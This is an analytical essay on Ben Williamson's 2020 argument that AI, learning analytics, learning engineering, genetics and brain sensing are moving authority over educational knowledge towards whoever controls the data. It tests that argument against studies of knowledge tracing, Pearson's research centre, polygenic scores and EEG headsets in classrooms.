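# Ben Williamson on AI and the new digital laboratories of education research

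## The 2020 paper and what it means by a digital laboratory

Ben Williamson is a senior lecturer in digital education at the University of Edinburgh, where he studies how data, software and the sciences enter education policy. He is an editor of the journal *Learning, Media and Technology* and, according to his University of Edinburgh page, *Dr Ben Williamson*, writes a research blog called *Code Acts in Education*.

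The *London Review of Education* published Williamson's twelve-page article *New digital laboratories of experimental knowledge production* on 21 July 2020. Williamson argues that AI, combined with the science of learning, is turning education research into an experimental science that runs on very large data sets. He says authority over educational knowledge is moving towards the people and machines that can handle such data. He uses "AI" to mean machine learning and data analytics as they stood in the late 2010s, before ChatGPT.

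The article belongs to a special feature on the human and ethical side of AI in schools, for which Sandra Leaton Gray and Natalia Kucirkova invited contributions as guest editors. The journal's collection page, London Review of Education's *AI and the Human in Education* (2021), lists nine pieces, five of them from that same day in July. The editorial, Leaton Gray and Kucirkova's *AI and the human in education* (2021), followed in March 2021. In it, they put Williamson's article first and stress what it says about AI systems and pupils' bodies. That is a fair account of the article's later pages, but its argument starts with researchers.

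### The fields around it

Artificial intelligence in education (AIED) is the research field that builds AI systems for teaching and learning and studies their effects. It grew out of the computer-assisted instruction and tutoring programs of the 1960s and 1970s and got its own journal in 1989. Its learned society, the IAIED Society, dates from 1993 and now has over 1,500 members in 40 countries, according to its *About AIED*. *Historical threads, missing links, and future directions in AI in education* (Williamson and Eynon, 2020), an editorial from the same year as the article, divides the field's work into tools for classrooms and the use of AI to understand and measure learning, and the digital laboratory concerns measurement.

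Learning analytics is the collection and analysis of data that learners leave in digital systems, to understand or improve learning. A 2011 definition included "optimising" learning and its environments. Fifteen years later, authors and reviewers could no longer agree on what belonged in the field, so its society set up a task force. *Reimagining Learning Analytics* (Manly, Divjak and colleagues, 2026) presents the resulting definition, which requires interpretation as well as analysis, and insights that are relevant to theory and that somebody can act on.

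Learning science is the study of how people learn. It draws mostly on psychology and cognitive science and does not require computers. Education data science, the broadest of these labels, covers the use of data mining, machine learning and statistics on educational data, in both universities and companies.

Suppose a team has a year of records from a maths app. The field its work belongs to depends on what it studies. If the team compares two algorithms to see which better predicts the next answer, Manly and colleagues would direct the paper to educational data mining, a neighbouring field that took shape around 2005. If the team turns the records into feedback for teachers, that is learning analytics. A study of how primary schools use the app's AI tutor probably suits AIED better, and a study of how children come to understand fractions, if it doesn't ask about analytics, belongs with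 the learning sciences. Williamson spends little time on these distinctions. He is interested in what the fields have in common, which is that researchers encounter learners as data.

### The microlaboratory of 2015

Williamson had explored this idea before in *Learning in the Digital Microlaboratory of Educational Data Science*, an essay he published with the Connected Learning Alliance on 30 November 2015. In it he asked where the new data scientists of education had come from and how they would change the study of learning. He called their expertise "CompPsy", a cross between computer science and psychology.

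Ethnographers study children in classrooms and psychologists bring them into laboratories, while data scientists study the traces that software records as children do tasks. Williamson called this setting a microlaboratory because it is small enough to write in code, although the same code can pool traces from very large numbers of children. He argued that moving research into software turns its subjects from embodied individuals into numerical patterns, models and charts. He quotes the head of a research centre at the publisher Pearson, who expected the new data to go beyond existing theories of learning.

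Williamson also argued in the essay that adaptive platforms, which adjust their material to each pupil, make pupils "constant subjects" of study. Unlike an ordinary experiment, which ends, such a platform has to keep diagnosing pupils for as long as they use it. His example was Pearson's partnership with Knewton, a company that promised its software would diagnose each student's proficiency at every concept. His evidence for this example was largely Knewton's own publicity, and he wrote about the spread of such platforms as a prospect.

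### One wrong answer

ASSISTments is an American platform on which teachers set maths problems and pupils get immediate feedback. In *FoundationalASSIST*, Worden, Heffernan and colleagues (2026) released 1.7 million answers that 5,000 pupils gave on the platform between 2019 and 2024. In one problem, a batch of spice mix takes ¾ cup of chili powder, and pupils have to work out how many batches 9 cups will make. The correct answer is 9 ÷ ¾ = 12, but a pupil types 27.

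The platform logs an anonymous code for the pupil, a code for the problem, the answer "27", whether it was correct (it wasn't), the number of hints the pupil asked for, whether the pupil looked up the solution first, and the time. Another file links the problem to a standard in the American school curriculum. Worden and colleagues interpret 27 as 9 × 3, with the rest of the fraction ignored. A pupil who writes 1/12 has made a different mistake by turning the relationship upside down.

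Next comes a model of what the pupil knows. The classic method is Bayesian Knowledge Tracing, in which a pupil either has a skill or lacks it and the program keeps a running probability, P, that the pupil has it. Two further numbers allow for luck: a slip rate s (a pupil with the skill gets it wrong anyway) and a guess rate g (a pupil without it gets it right). After a wrong answer, Bayes' rule gives

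P(has the skill, given a wrong answer) = P·s / [P·s + (1 − P)(1 − g)].

Then the program adds a small chance, t, that the pupil learned the skill from this attempt. With invented values of P = 0.5, s = 0.1, g = 0.2 and t = 0.1, the wrong answer lowers the estimate to 0.05/0.45, or about 0.11, and the learning step raises it to 0.20. A correct answer would have raised the estimate to about 0.84, including the learning step.

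The pupil who wrote 27 and the pupil who wrote 1/12 both get an estimate of 0.20, because the model uses only whether each answer was right or wrong. Earlier public releases of ASSISTments data recorded only that about each answer. The estimates also depend on circumstances that have little to do with the child. In *A Case Study Reexamining the Cold-Start Problem in Knowledge Tracing Models*, Zhang, Baker and colleagues (2026) fitted this model and three others to the newer records and found that their accuracy varied with how much practice a pupil had done and with the format of the question.

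A platform can use such an estimate to choose the same pupil's next problem, though a simpler rule may be enough. ASSISTments' older practice sets moved a pupil on after three right answers in a row. One pupil's results can also affect what later pupils see through E-TRIALS, a tool that outside researchers use to run experiments inside ASSISTments. A researcher might write two hints for the spice problem, have the software assign one to each pupil at random, and compare how the two groups do afterwards. IES, the research institute of the US Department of Education, describes a project to build this randomisation into free curriculum materials, together with a "best-so-far" support system that runs experiments at scale. If a warning about the denominator did better, later pupils could get that warning, partly because of an earlier pupil's 27.

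Researchers who use E-TRIALS receive eight files, described on its *ETP Data Files* page. They cover pupils' actions, hint requests, and earlier and later performance, along with school-level figures on race and on free and reduced-price lunches. The records are anonymous, but E-TRIALS's *Terms of use* warn that someone might still be able to identify a pupil or teacher by using outside information. ASSISTments promises never to sell data. Eedi, another maths platform, shared its records more openly. *Instructions and Guide for Diagnostic Questions* (2020) offered over 20 million answers from pupils to entrants in a public prediction contest.

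Zhang and colleagues say that most platforms share much less, partly because removing identities from records is slow and costly. They describe a proposed remedy, SafeInsights, still under development, in which the data never leave the platform. A researcher sends in analysis code, the platform's staff check and run it, and the researcher gets back only aggregate results, after a further check. This is good for privacy, but it also means that the platform decides which questions anyone may use the data to study. That comes close to the power that worries Williamson, even where the people in charge seem keen to share, as with ASSISTments.

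### From clicks to bodies

In the 2020 article, Williamson calls the research behind such laboratories AILSci, his abbreviation for experimental approaches that combine AI with learning science. He includes data-heavy learning science in general, learning engineering (a profession that designs teaching with engineering methods and data) and precision education, the proposal to tailor teaching to individuals using psychological, brain or genetic data. He grants that these are not "entirely symmetrical", and in fact they differ quite a lot. The spice-mix example needs no biology, and a reader could accept his whole account of learning platforms while doubting that genetics will ever matter much in a classroom.

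Biology is nevertheless the main thing the article adds to the essay. In 2015 the traces were clicks, answers and log files. A year later, *Coding the biodigital child* (Williamson, 2016) already argued that digital analyses of children depend on biological and neurological knowledge of the body. By 2020 the data come directly from the body, as DNA and brainwaves. A digital laboratory in this fuller sense is a research setting that exists in computer systems as much as in rooms, and its experimental material is learners' data traces, including traces from inside their bodies. The mainstream has since moved some way in this direction. Manly and colleagues include sensors for physiological signs of learning among the data sources that learning analytics permits, though their list gives little indication of how often anyone uses them.

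To analyse these laboratories Williamson borrows the term "research assemblage" from Fox and Alldred (2018). It covers everything bound together in a piece of research. Their version takes in the events under study, the research tools, the recording and analysis technologies, software and hardware, theories and hypotheses, earlier literature and findings, the data, the researchers, and the places where they work. For AILSci he groups the parts under five headings, and the maths problem has something to put under each:

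- learning events and bodies: a pupil trying to divide 9 by ¾;
- machines and infrastructures that trace them: the platform and its logging software;
- theories and disciplinary knowledge: the idea that a pupil either has a skill or lacks it;
- data from AI techniques: the logged "27" and the estimate of 0.20;
- researchers and their institutions: the data scientists, their universities and the platform's staff.

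The list includes a child, a theory and a server because Fox and Alldred hold that every method is "micropolitical", in that it makes some findings and actions possible and rules out others. A file of right and wrong answers can't show why a pupil multiplied by three. Worden and colleagues put the original answers back because they wanted to ask that kind of question. So the tools constrain their users, as Williamson says, but users can notice the constraint and rebuild the tools.

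### The argument in steps

The article has three cases: learning engineering, molecular genetics and neuroimaging. AIED and learning analytics are its setting. Williamson works by reading documents (an OECD report, the web pages of companies and professional bodies, a geneticist's popular book) alongside social theory, and he reports no new measurements, interviews or laboratory visits. Put as premises and conclusions, the argument runs roughly like this:

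1. Experts who combine data science with psychology, genetics or neuroscience are gaining authority over educational questions.
2. The machines these experts use help to determine what they can know about learning.
3. Continuous sensing of pupils is replacing periodic measurement.
4. Therefore power over educational knowledge is shifting to those who control the data and the machines, and away from research that studies learning in its social and cultural setting.
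5. Therefore, too, the objects of education research are changing, so that "learning" increasingly means what the machines can register.

Learning engineering supports the claim about experts, genetics the claim about machines, and brain imaging the claim about sensing. Documents of this kind are decent evidence of what influential organisations want, but much weaker evidence of how far authority has already moved. Showing that would take something like a count of grants, appointments or citations in policy. Williamson is aware of this and asks for "further empirical scrutiny".

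The conclusion about power also depends on an unstated assumption that the new knowledge displaces the old. A ministry could fund both brain research and classroom ethnography. Williamson says that displacement is happening, and points to the support that the OECD and the Chan Zuckerberg Initiative, Mark Zuckerberg and Priscilla Chan's philanthropy, give to the science of learning. But he is more cautious when he writes that the change "potentially" has winners and losers and that the new experts' power is "likely to grow".

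The conclusion about objects is better supported if it means only that methods select what researchers see. For a small example, two different mistakes become a single 0.20. Williamson makes the stronger claim that methods help bring their objects into being, for which he relies on a separate theory of performativity.

The best support for the claim about sensing comes from outside Williamson's cases. Knowledge tracing updates its estimate of what a pupil knows after every answer, and it needs only a keyboard. The brainwave projects he describes were still in development and trials in 2020.

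## Who produces educational knowledge: data scientists, learning engineers and companies

Williamson had claimed before the 2020 article that a new kind of expert was gaining authority over education. He set out his reasoning in *Who owns educational theory?* (2017), which compares a university laboratory with a company's research centre. He argues that few education departments have the records, algorithms and staff to study learning on a large scale, so the organisations that do have them gain control by making the discoveries and, eventually, the theories.

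He frames this with ideas from the French sociologist Pierre Bourdieu, who described a field as an arena where people compete for economic, cultural and social capital (money, recognised knowledge and useful connections). Williamson adds "methodological capital", meaning skill in analysing big data, the ability to win funding and partners, and the ability to produce knowledge that prevails over rival accounts of education.

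### Stanford and Pearson

Doctoral students at Stanford University founded the Lytics Lab in 2012 under Roy Pea, a professor of education and learning sciences. Stanford was offering online courses open to huge numbers of people, and the lab set out to study the data from these courses. Its later projects included tools to predict which students would drop out.

Williamson's strongest evidence concerns the lab's ties to companies, foundations and government. In 2014 Pea published a report on building up learning analytics, funded by the Gates and MacArthur foundations. The meetings behind it brought Stanford researchers together with people from Pearson, Intel, Khan Academy, Coursera, testing agencies, the White House and the US Department of Education. Pea called for a new profession of data scientists who are also learning scientists, and for "a model of the learner" that would predict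 what each person needs next. He wanted the model to cover motivation and persistence as well as knowledge, and mentioned webcams, eye tracking and skin temperature as possible data sources. Still, his list of skills for the profession included sociocultural principles of learning and an awareness of ethical concerns, so at least on paper he meant to include some social research.

John Behrens, an educational psychologist who was at those meetings, founded Pearson's Center for Digital Data, Analytics and Adaptive Learning, also in 2012. DiCerbo and Behrens's *Impacts of the Digital Ocean on Education* (2014) describes the center's vision. In this vision, software records what a learner does on a device, looks for patterns in the record, updates a profile of the learner, and uses the profile to suggest what to do next. It might tell a learner that she forgot to carry the eight in a single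 task, or conclude from many tasks that she is good at multiplication. Knowledge tracing works in much the same way, but the two Pearson researchers also wanted to include games and activity outside school.

In a 2013 paper Behrens predicted a "theory gap", in which results from the new data would accumulate much faster than theories that could make sense of them. Williamson took this as a bid by Pearson to write the missing theories itself. In *Digital methodologies of education governance* (2016) he had already called the company a "methodological gatekeeper", and argued that its centre assumed patterns in big data are meaningful without prior theory.

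The centre's own report doesn't fit that description very well. DiCerbo and Behrens call data "only a representation or symbol" of what happens in the world, and describe many parts of their vision as "aspirational". One of the grander passages that Williamson quotes as theirs, about data arriving in real time from pupils' daily activities, comes from the foreword by Michael Barber, Pearson's chief education adviser. This matters because a company's executives can believe things about data that its researchers don't. Pearson also ran Williamson's criticism of the theory gap on its own blog and published a response, which surprised the Canadian education writer Stephen Downes when he linked to it in *Educational data, Pearson and the 'theory gap'*. Companies that control access to data don't usually publish their critics, though doing so requires much less of them than sharing the data.

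### From owning data to selling a theory

From 2011 Knewton, the adaptive learning company, supplied the analytics behind many of Pearson's online products. Its software relied on a "knowledge graph", a map of the links between academic concepts. If a pupil kept failing to divide by fractions, the software would follow the links back, find that she also struggled with multiplying fractions, and send her to that topic first. It could revise its estimate of which route worked best with each answer from any pupil.

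Before any of this can happen, somebody has to divide the subject into concepts and label each piece of content. Williamson points out that the people who do this rely on a theory, which in Knewton's case comes from psychology and cognitive science. According to this theory, knowledge consists of separate modules, and people learn best when each person follows their own route through them. The data can be used to improve the routes, but they are much less likely to reveal that dividing knowledge into modules was a mistake.

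Williamson goes on to argue that the company builds its model of learning into a product and protects it as intellectual property. Schools buy the product, and their pupils' use of it generates more data, which the company can offer to policymakers as evidence that the product works. In his account, a private firm therefore ends up owning a theory of learning, the means of applying it and most of the evidence about it. Pearson's 2016 partnership with IBM, in which the two companies planned to put the Watson system into Pearson courseware as a virtual tutor, fits this pattern.

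Williamson's point about built-in theory seems right, since no program can recommend a next step without some assumption about how people learn. The order of a textbook's chapters also reflects a theory, but a teacher can read the textbook and skip a chapter, while a proprietary algorithm is closed to her and to outside researchers. His claim about evidence and policy is more speculative. He supports it with Knewton's and IBM's descriptions of their own products, and he presents government approval of such companies as something that could happen in the near future.

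### The learning engineer

By 2020 Williamson's main example was the profession of learning engineering. Herbert Simon, the AI pioneer, coined the term at Carnegie Mellon University in the 1960s. It resurfaced around 2013 at technology-focused American universities, notably Carnegie Mellon and MIT. The Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE), which sets many of the world's technical standards, then took it up through a consortium called ICICLE. According to Williamson, ICICLE had over 60 member organisations, including Google, HP and IBM, and was working on competency frameworks and data standards for the new profession.

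Williamson names two powerful sponsors of the wider science of learning. The Chan Zuckerberg Initiative invested in the field, and its director of learning science promoted learning engineers as people who could interpret everything from clickstreams to brain sensing. The OECD, the intergovernmental organisation behind the PISA school tests, published a report in 2019 that combined cognitive science, neuroscience and biomedicine with machine learning and engineering. It recommended using big data and AI to improve education through "science-based actions".

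Williamson says these people are acquiring "expert power", and draws on the political economist William Davies to explain it. Davies argues that as the public lost trust in institutions and official statistics, big data came to look more objective, and power passed to those who could analyse and explain it. Williamson had set out the details in a post for the Connected Learning Alliance, *Examining Elite Data Power* (2017). Davies distinguishes "cyborg intermediaries", the combinations of software and people that detect what is happening in real time, from "diplomatic intermediaries", who turn the numbers into a story for governments and the public. Williamson treats Knewton's software and Pearson's analysts as cyborg intermediaries, and Pearson's glossy reports and well-known spokespeople as diplomatic ones.

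Davies was writing about finance, and the idea is somewhat weaker when applied to schools, because an education ministry that dislikes a platform's account of its pupils still has its own exams and inspectors. Williamson also writes that data scientists "confer on themselves" new authority by claiming ownership of data and knowledge production, but nobody can do that alone, because authority depends on other people deferring to it. The OECD is therefore his most important evidence, since it is an outside body that governments listen to, although ministries still decide whether to follow its recommendations.

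### Displacement and how to measure it

Williamson's strongest claim in this part of the 2020 article is that owning data gives the new experts power over knowledge production, "displacing other forms of culturally situated and socially oriented enquiry". Such enquiry would include an ethnography of how bilingual pupils are treated in a classroom, or a study of how poverty affects homework. He gives no figures for its decline.

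This kind of research may not have held the position that data science is supposed to have taken from it. In the 2016 article, Williamson says that psychology dominated attempts to model learning throughout the twentieth century. If so, the newcomers have mostly joined or supplanted psychologists. Sociologists and anthropologists may well have lost ground too, but from a weaker starting position, and the argument needs an account of what that position was.

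Pearson is an awkward example too, because a company that drops its research centre after a few years is a poor candidate for the new home of educational theory. Williamson reports that the centre appeared to have closed in a 2016 restructuring, amid falling revenues, four years after it opened. Pearson did keep the expertise, though, and applied it to products, much as Williamson said it would. According to his *Resume & Curriculum Vitae* (2024), Behrens ran the centre until 2015 and then founded another Pearson laboratory, for advanced computing and data science, which emphasised moving innovations into products. He also led the partnership with IBM and worked on Pearson's AI products until 2021, before going to the University of Notre Dame.

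The same CV does support him on the network. It lists a 2018 chapter by Behrens and others, paid for by the Gates Foundation, in a book whose editors included Roy Pea of Stanford and Bror Saxberg, the learning engineering advocate at the Chan Zuckerberg Initiative. These people plainly knew each other and were building a field together. Finding out whether other fields shrank as a result would take evidence of other kinds:

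- **Funding:** the amount and share of education research grants going to each kind of method, from well before 2012 to the present.
- **Citations:** whether articles about learning cite fewer social and cultural studies than they used to, and more studies of platform data.
- **Policy references:** what kinds of research ministries and the OECD cite when they justify a decision.
- **Hiring:** the training of the people whom education faculties appoint, and of the people they replace.

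A falling share of funded projects would not be enough to show that data science had displaced ethnography. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a funder supports 100 ethnographic projects out of 1,000 in one year, and 100 out of 1,500 a decade later. The share has dropped from 10% to under 7%, but the number of ethnographic projects is the same. To show displacement, a researcher would need to find that data science received money or posts that would otherwise have gone to ethnography. Hiring is probably the best place to look, because a department with one vacancy has to choose between the two.

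### The learning engineers' own case

In Henriksen, Mishra and colleagues' interview *Designing for Complexity at Scale* (2026), Danielle McNamara, a psychologist who directs the Learning Engineering Institute at Arizona State University, defends learning engineering. The interviewers work at the same university and don't press her much, but her account differs from Williamson's. She says the field never centres on a theory, but starts with a practical problem and uses whatever disciplines might help. The interviewers' example is first-year students who can't make sense of academic texts. Research on reading comprehension would be part of the answer, which might also involve course design, financial pressure, university policy and whether the students feel they belong. Learning engineers would then compare results before and after a change, as experimenters do, and revise the design.

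On this account, there is room for social research but little interest in filling Behrens's theory gap. McNamara is also sceptical of the AI "magic tutor". She thinks the main obstacle to personalised learning is the calendar, which gives every student the same seven weeks for calculus. A sociologist of education could have made this point about institutions.

McNamara's account of data supports Williamson more. In 2021 she asked her own university to become a platform for research, rather than wait for digital platforms to open their records to researchers. The project, Learning@Scale, combines demographic records, grades, discussion boards and logs from the university's course software, at an institution with over 180,000 students. She expected it to take six months, but three years later she was still describing the difficulties, such as ten versions of one name in different systems. Her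 team has built a database with names removed from the discussions, and hopes to release it publicly for learning scientists and linguists. Few universities could afford this. McNamara wants to share what she has, as do the people behind ASSISTments, but her experience confirms that only people with access to the data can do this research.

A field that puts problems before theories must still choose which problems matter, and that choice can itself reflect a theory. An institution that sees its problem as course completion will collect different data from one concerned with whether students can argue with what they read.

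### ICICLE and the Chan Zuckerberg Initiative in 2026

ICICLE has survived on a modest scale. It has dropped "Industry" from its name and is now the International Consortium for Innovation and Collaboration in Learning Engineering. It describes itself as a volunteer organisation within an IEEE standards committee. It runs monthly calls and nine interest groups, and lists conferences in 2019, 2022, 2023 and 2024. In November 2026 it was still inviting people to help shape its competency framework, at a webinar called "Will the Real Learning Engineer Please Stand Up?". After nine years the profession hasn't settled what its members need to know, so it is hard to see learning engineering as the dominant authority in education research.

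Universities are beginning to adopt learning engineering, though. ICICLE's *May 2026 Newsletter* (2026) announced a learning engineering concentration within a Master of Education at Johns Hopkins University, starting that autumn. TED University in Turkey has reworked its training of new teachers around the approach, according to ICICLE's *March 2026 Newsletter* (2026). Williamson had stressed that education data science is often based in other departments, beyond the reach of education researchers, but both of these programmes belong to schools of education. Adoption by education faculties may spread learning engineering further than any consortium could.

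The Chan Zuckerberg Initiative has changed more. In *An update from our founders*, Zuckerberg and Chan wrote that Biohub, their biology research organisation, would get "the vast majority" of their resources, although their other philanthropy would continue. In February, Fortune (2026) reported layoffs at the Initiative and a further step back from education. Fortune reported separately that a school for low-income families that Chan co-founded was due to close after the 2025–26 school year. In 2020 Williamson expected the new experts' power to grow as the OECD and the Initiative kept promoting the science of learning, but the Initiative's founders have since made biology their funding priority.

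The Initiative's remaining education work may nevertheless reach more classrooms than before. In September 2025 the Initiative renamed this work Learning Commons and, as *Scaling Proven Learning Practices* (2025) explains, published a dataset called Knowledge Graph. It contains the academic standards of all 50 American states in four subjects, breaks the maths standards into smaller skills, and links each skill to those that come before and after it. The announcement compares this to "assigning a latitude and a longitude to every skill". A year later Ira Apfel, in *Learning Commons Launches Open Platform for K-12 Edtech* (2026), reported more than 70 partners, including OpenAI and Anthropic, and about 20,000 downloads. The maths platform Eedi has contributed its data. Learning Commons says the graph supplies standards and learning progressions to versions of ChatGPT and Claude for teachers,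 and that it receives no information about students.

Knewton kept its knowledge graph private, whereas this one is free and openly licensed, so anyone can inspect or alter it. That removes much of the worry about a company owning a theory of learning, but very little of the worry about building one into products. If many classroom tools use the same file to determine what pupils should learn before fractions, its editors have considerable influence over teaching without owning any pupil records. A small developer could build a different graph, but Karl Rectanus, who runs the reading company Really Great Reading, told Apfel that building its own version would have taken months. Apfel also notes that critics question whether a private organisation should shape school infrastructure at all.

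## Genetic scores, brain sensors and the claim that methods make their objects

Williamson's two biological cases are genetics and brain imaging. Genetics is easier to check, because geneticists have published a good deal since 2020 about how well DNA predicts schooling.

### From three million people to one number

Any two people's DNA is almost identical, but there are millions of known places where people commonly differ by a single chemical letter. Because people inherit DNA from both parents, each person has zero, one or two copies of a given letter at each place. A genome-wide association study tests these variants one at a time to see whether people with more copies tend to have more or less of some trait, such as years of schooling. Running so many tests would produce many false positives, so geneticists accept a variant only if chance alone would give such a strong result less than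 once in 20 million tries.

Genetic studies of schooling need very large samples because each variant has a small effect. The first large study, in 2013, had about 125,000 participants and found three variants, which explained roughly 0.02% of the differences between people, according to *Socio-economic status is a social construct with heritable components and genetic consequences*. Okbay, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Polygenic prediction of educational attainment within and between families*, studied three million people and found 3,952 variants. One extra copy of a typical variant was associated with 1.4 more weeks of schooling, and most effects were between 0.9 and 3.5 weeks.

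A polygenic score adds up these small associations for one person. In the formula, which *Genetics of educational attainment and social problem behaviors* sets out, x is the number of copies that person i has of variant j, and w is the weight that the association study gave to that variant:

score of person i = Σⱼ (wⱼ × xᵢⱼ)

Suppose only three variants mattered, with weights of 0.9, 1.4 and 3.5 weeks per copy. A pupil with two copies of the first, one of the second and none of the third scores 1.8 + 1.4 + 0 = 3.2 weeks. A classmate with none, one and two copies scores 0 + 1.4 + 7.0 = 8.4 weeks. The calculation predicts that the classmate will stay in education about five weeks longer, but does not explain why. Okbay and colleagues' main score is the same kind of sum over roughly a million variants, most of them too weak to pass the significance test alone.

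### Plomin's proposal and the machinery behind it

Robert Plomin, a behavioural geneticist at King's College London, wants schools to use such scores. In his 2018 book *Blueprint* he argued that they predict each pupil's strengths and weaknesses, so that schools could "intervene early to prevent problems and promote promise". This is the boldest version of precision education. DNA suits it because it doesn't change, so a school could have the score before a child had sat any test. *Predicting educational achievement from DNA* (Selzam, Krapohl and colleagues, 2016), a paper from Plomin's own team, found that an early version of such a score explained up to 9% of the variance in achievement at 16 among British pupils.

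Williamson identifies what had to exist before anyone could make this proposal, including biobanks, chips that read DNA, laboratory robots, pattern-finding algorithms and the scientists who use them. He calls the whole a "thinking infrastructure", a term from Geoffrey Bowker and colleagues for a network of people and machines that shapes what can be noticed, thought and acted on. He also uses the literary theorist Katherine Hayles's idea of a "cognitive assemblage", in which people and technical systems both interpret information and make choices, and each affects what the other comes to know.

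Bowker's idea fits genetics well. Nobody could discover by watching pupils that a variant is associated with ten extra days of schooling. The equipment and the routines around it also leave things out. For example, *Can education be personalised using pupils' genetic data?* (Morris, Davies and Davey Smith, 2020) used DNA from children born in and around Bristol in the early 1990s. A commercial chip had read about half a million variants, and software had filled in others by comparing the data with some 31,000 reference genomes. Geneticists had already removed rare variants and all the children of non-European ancestry, so a score from this data set could reveal nothing about either.

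About three quarters of Okbay and colleagues' three million people were customers of 23andMe, a company that sells DNA tests to the public. Morris and colleagues took their weights from a version of an earlier study that excluded the company's customers, which cut the sample from 1.1 million people to about 763,000. This reliance on one company is better evidence for Williamson's worry about who controls educational data than anything in the Knewton case.

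Hayles's idea adds less, because people decided to exclude the rare variants, and a chip that reads DNA makes no choice in any interesting sense. Williamson could drop the claim about machine cognition and keep his point about the infrastructure.

### What a score can tell a school about one pupil

Okbay and colleagues tested their score on two American samples that they had not used to calculate its weights. It explained 15.8% of the variance in years of schooling in a sample followed since adolescence, and 12.0% in a sample of people over 50. In the younger sample, 7% of people in the lowest tenth of scores had a college degree, against 71% in the highest tenth. Okbay and colleagues still warn that the score can't meaningfully predict how far an individual will go in education.

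Some arithmetic shows how both can be true. Suppose that years of schooling have a standard deviation of three years (an invented figure). Guessing the average for everyone would typically be wrong by about three years. A score that explains 16% of the variance leaves 84% unexplained, so the typical error falls to 3 × √0.84, or about 2.75 years, an improvement of three months. In a large group the individual errors mostly cancel out, so the averages of high and low scorers can be far apart, but a teacher using the score to predict one pupil's schooling still faces the full error.

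Morris and colleagues compared the scores with what schools already know about their pupils. They linked the DNA of 3,453 pupils to national exam records. A score built from all the available variants explained 12.9% of the variance in results at 16, beyond what age and sex explained. A narrower score, which used only the 1,271 variants that had passed the significance test, explained 3.4%. Results at 14, together with age and sex, explained 65.1%. The genetic scores explained almost no further variance once the researchers accounted for earlier results.

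They also imagined a headteacher who wants to identify the pupils who will be in the top tenth at 16. In a year group of 1,000, there are 100 such pupils. If the head chose the 100 pupils with the highest genetic scores, about 24 of the choices would be right. Choosing by the records available at age 11 would get about 51 right, and choosing at random about 10. The genetic score is clearly better than chance, but it would still miss about 76 of the 100 top pupils and select others in their place.

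Plomin could object that this is the wrong test, since he wants to help children before they have any results. *Polygenic score prediction within and between sibling pairs* gives the example of using the scores to predict which children will struggle to read. In *It is time to get real when trying to predict educational performance*, a commentary on the Bristol study, Janssens (2020) makes the related point that researchers should design prediction studies around the intended use, such as finding pupils who will probably leave school without the grades they need.

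The objection is fair, but the Bristol data barely support it. At age 7 the broader score correlated 0.26 with achievement, while parents' social position, which a school can learn from a questionnaire, correlated 0.30. Adding the score to what schools know from their own records, such as eligibility for free school meals, did explain a further 4.8 percentage points of the variance. So the score may be slightly useful at the very start of school, if parents would agree to a DNA test for such a small benefit.

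Better scores have narrowed the gap only slightly. Okbay and colleagues nearly tripled the previous study's sample and improved on its predictions by about a fifth. A new Dutch study of more than 15,000 people found DNA about as strongly linked to school performance as parents' education. The full headline of VU Amsterdam's *DNA is as strongly linked to school performance as parents’ education* (2026) adds that DNA "cannot predict a child's future".

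### The parents in the score

A child's genetic score partly reflects the child's surroundings. Parents who spent many years in education pass on their genetic variants, and they often provide money, books and help with homework too. *Gene-environment correlation* reports a correlation of 0.31 between twins' education scores and their families' socioeconomic status. An association study of unrelated people can't separate the effects of the variants from those of the surroundings.

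Family studies can isolate the direct effect of a person's own DNA, because chance decides which of a parent's two copies of a gene a child inherits. If researchers know both parents' scores, they can identify the part of the child's score that resulted from chance. Okbay and colleagues estimated that this direct effect accounted for only about 31% of the education score's explanatory power, compared with 83% for height. The education score explained an average of 13.3% of the variance, so the direct effect explained about 4%.

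Norwegian data support a milder version of the same conclusion. Corfield, Shadrin and colleagues (2026), in *Family genetic designs in MoBa provide insights into health and functioning*, estimated how much of the variation in ten-year-olds' national test results common genetic variants could explain in total, which is more than any existing score can predict. The estimate fell from 31% to 22% when they controlled for the parents' DNA. Of 26 variants that had passed the significance test, one still did, though the family analysis was also less precise. Children in the top tenth for achievement had, on average, inherited higher genetic scores than the average of their two parents' scores. Family background can't explain that difference, so the direct genetic effect is real, though much smaller than the raw score suggests.

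Williamson cites a review of the field and its "ugly history" by Daphne Martschenko, Sam Trejo and Benjamin Domingue on the risk that precision education will bring biological discrimination back into schools. He recalls that the psychologist Alfred Binet's tests compared a child's mental age with their actual age, and that later testers turned IQ into a prediction of any child's future, an idea eugenicists took up. A school that treated a polygenic score as a measure of natural ability would repeat the mistake, because it would credit some children's DNA with advantages that came from their parents' circumstances.

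The scores also work much better for some children than for others. Geneticists have built them almost entirely from data on people of European ancestry. Among Americans of African ancestry, Okbay and colleagues' score explained only 1.3% of the variance in schooling in the older sample and 2.3% in the younger one. Morris and colleagues warn that using such scores across a whole school system could produce systematic errors and unequal treatment.

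Weak prediction therefore makes Williamson's warning more serious, because a school that relied on the scores would make many mistakes, spread unevenly among pupils. It also counts against his expectation that the new experts' power will grow, at least in genetics. Morris and colleagues wrote in 2020 that no existing policy relied on predictions of this kind. *Implications of the genomic revolution for education research and policy* says that policies based on individual pupils' DNA are unlikely to be politically acceptable or feasible. Much of the case against Plomin's proposal comes from researchers who build and test polygenic scores. They have the expertise Williamson describes, and they have used it to tell schools that the scores aren't much use to them. This is somewhat reassuring, but the history of IQ suggests that a measure can become influential without being very accurate about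 individuals.

### Reading brainwaves in class

Electroencephalography (EEG) records tiny changes in voltage on the scalp, produced by large groups of brain cells acting together. A headset holds electrodes against the head and records the voltage as a set of wavy lines. Software can separate these into slower and faster rhythms and compare them with recordings from people who were, for example, concentrating or resting. The headset measures voltage, and "attention" is an inference from it. The inference can be wrong if the comparison recordings came from very different people or tasks, or if the software misclassifies a blink as brain activity.

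Williamson describes three projects. The Precision Learning Center at the University of California, San Francisco, worked with two brain-imaging laboratories, BrainLENS and Neuroscape, to record students' thinking and emotions using EEG. Stanford University and the Synapse School in Silicon Valley ran the Brainwave Learning Center. Pupils wore EEG nets and headsets during learning exercises in its recording studio at the school. BrainCo, a start-up that began in a Harvard incubator, made a headband called FocusEDU. It had also joined with an education technology company to create a platform that would use machine learning and brain data to choose each student's learning routines.

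Williamson interprets these projects through "sensory power", a concept from Engin Isin and Evelyn Ruppert. They start from the philosopher Michel Foucault's account of how modern states govern populations through statistics that officials collect at intervals. They argue that digital devices have added a form of power that works by tracking individuals continuously, in or near real time. Williamson says people exercise this power over pupils when they use the data to intervene in the bodily processes behind learning. By that standard, BrainCo's platform is the clearest example, since a change in a pupil's brain signal could change her next task, whereas the two university projects, as he describes them, only recorded data.

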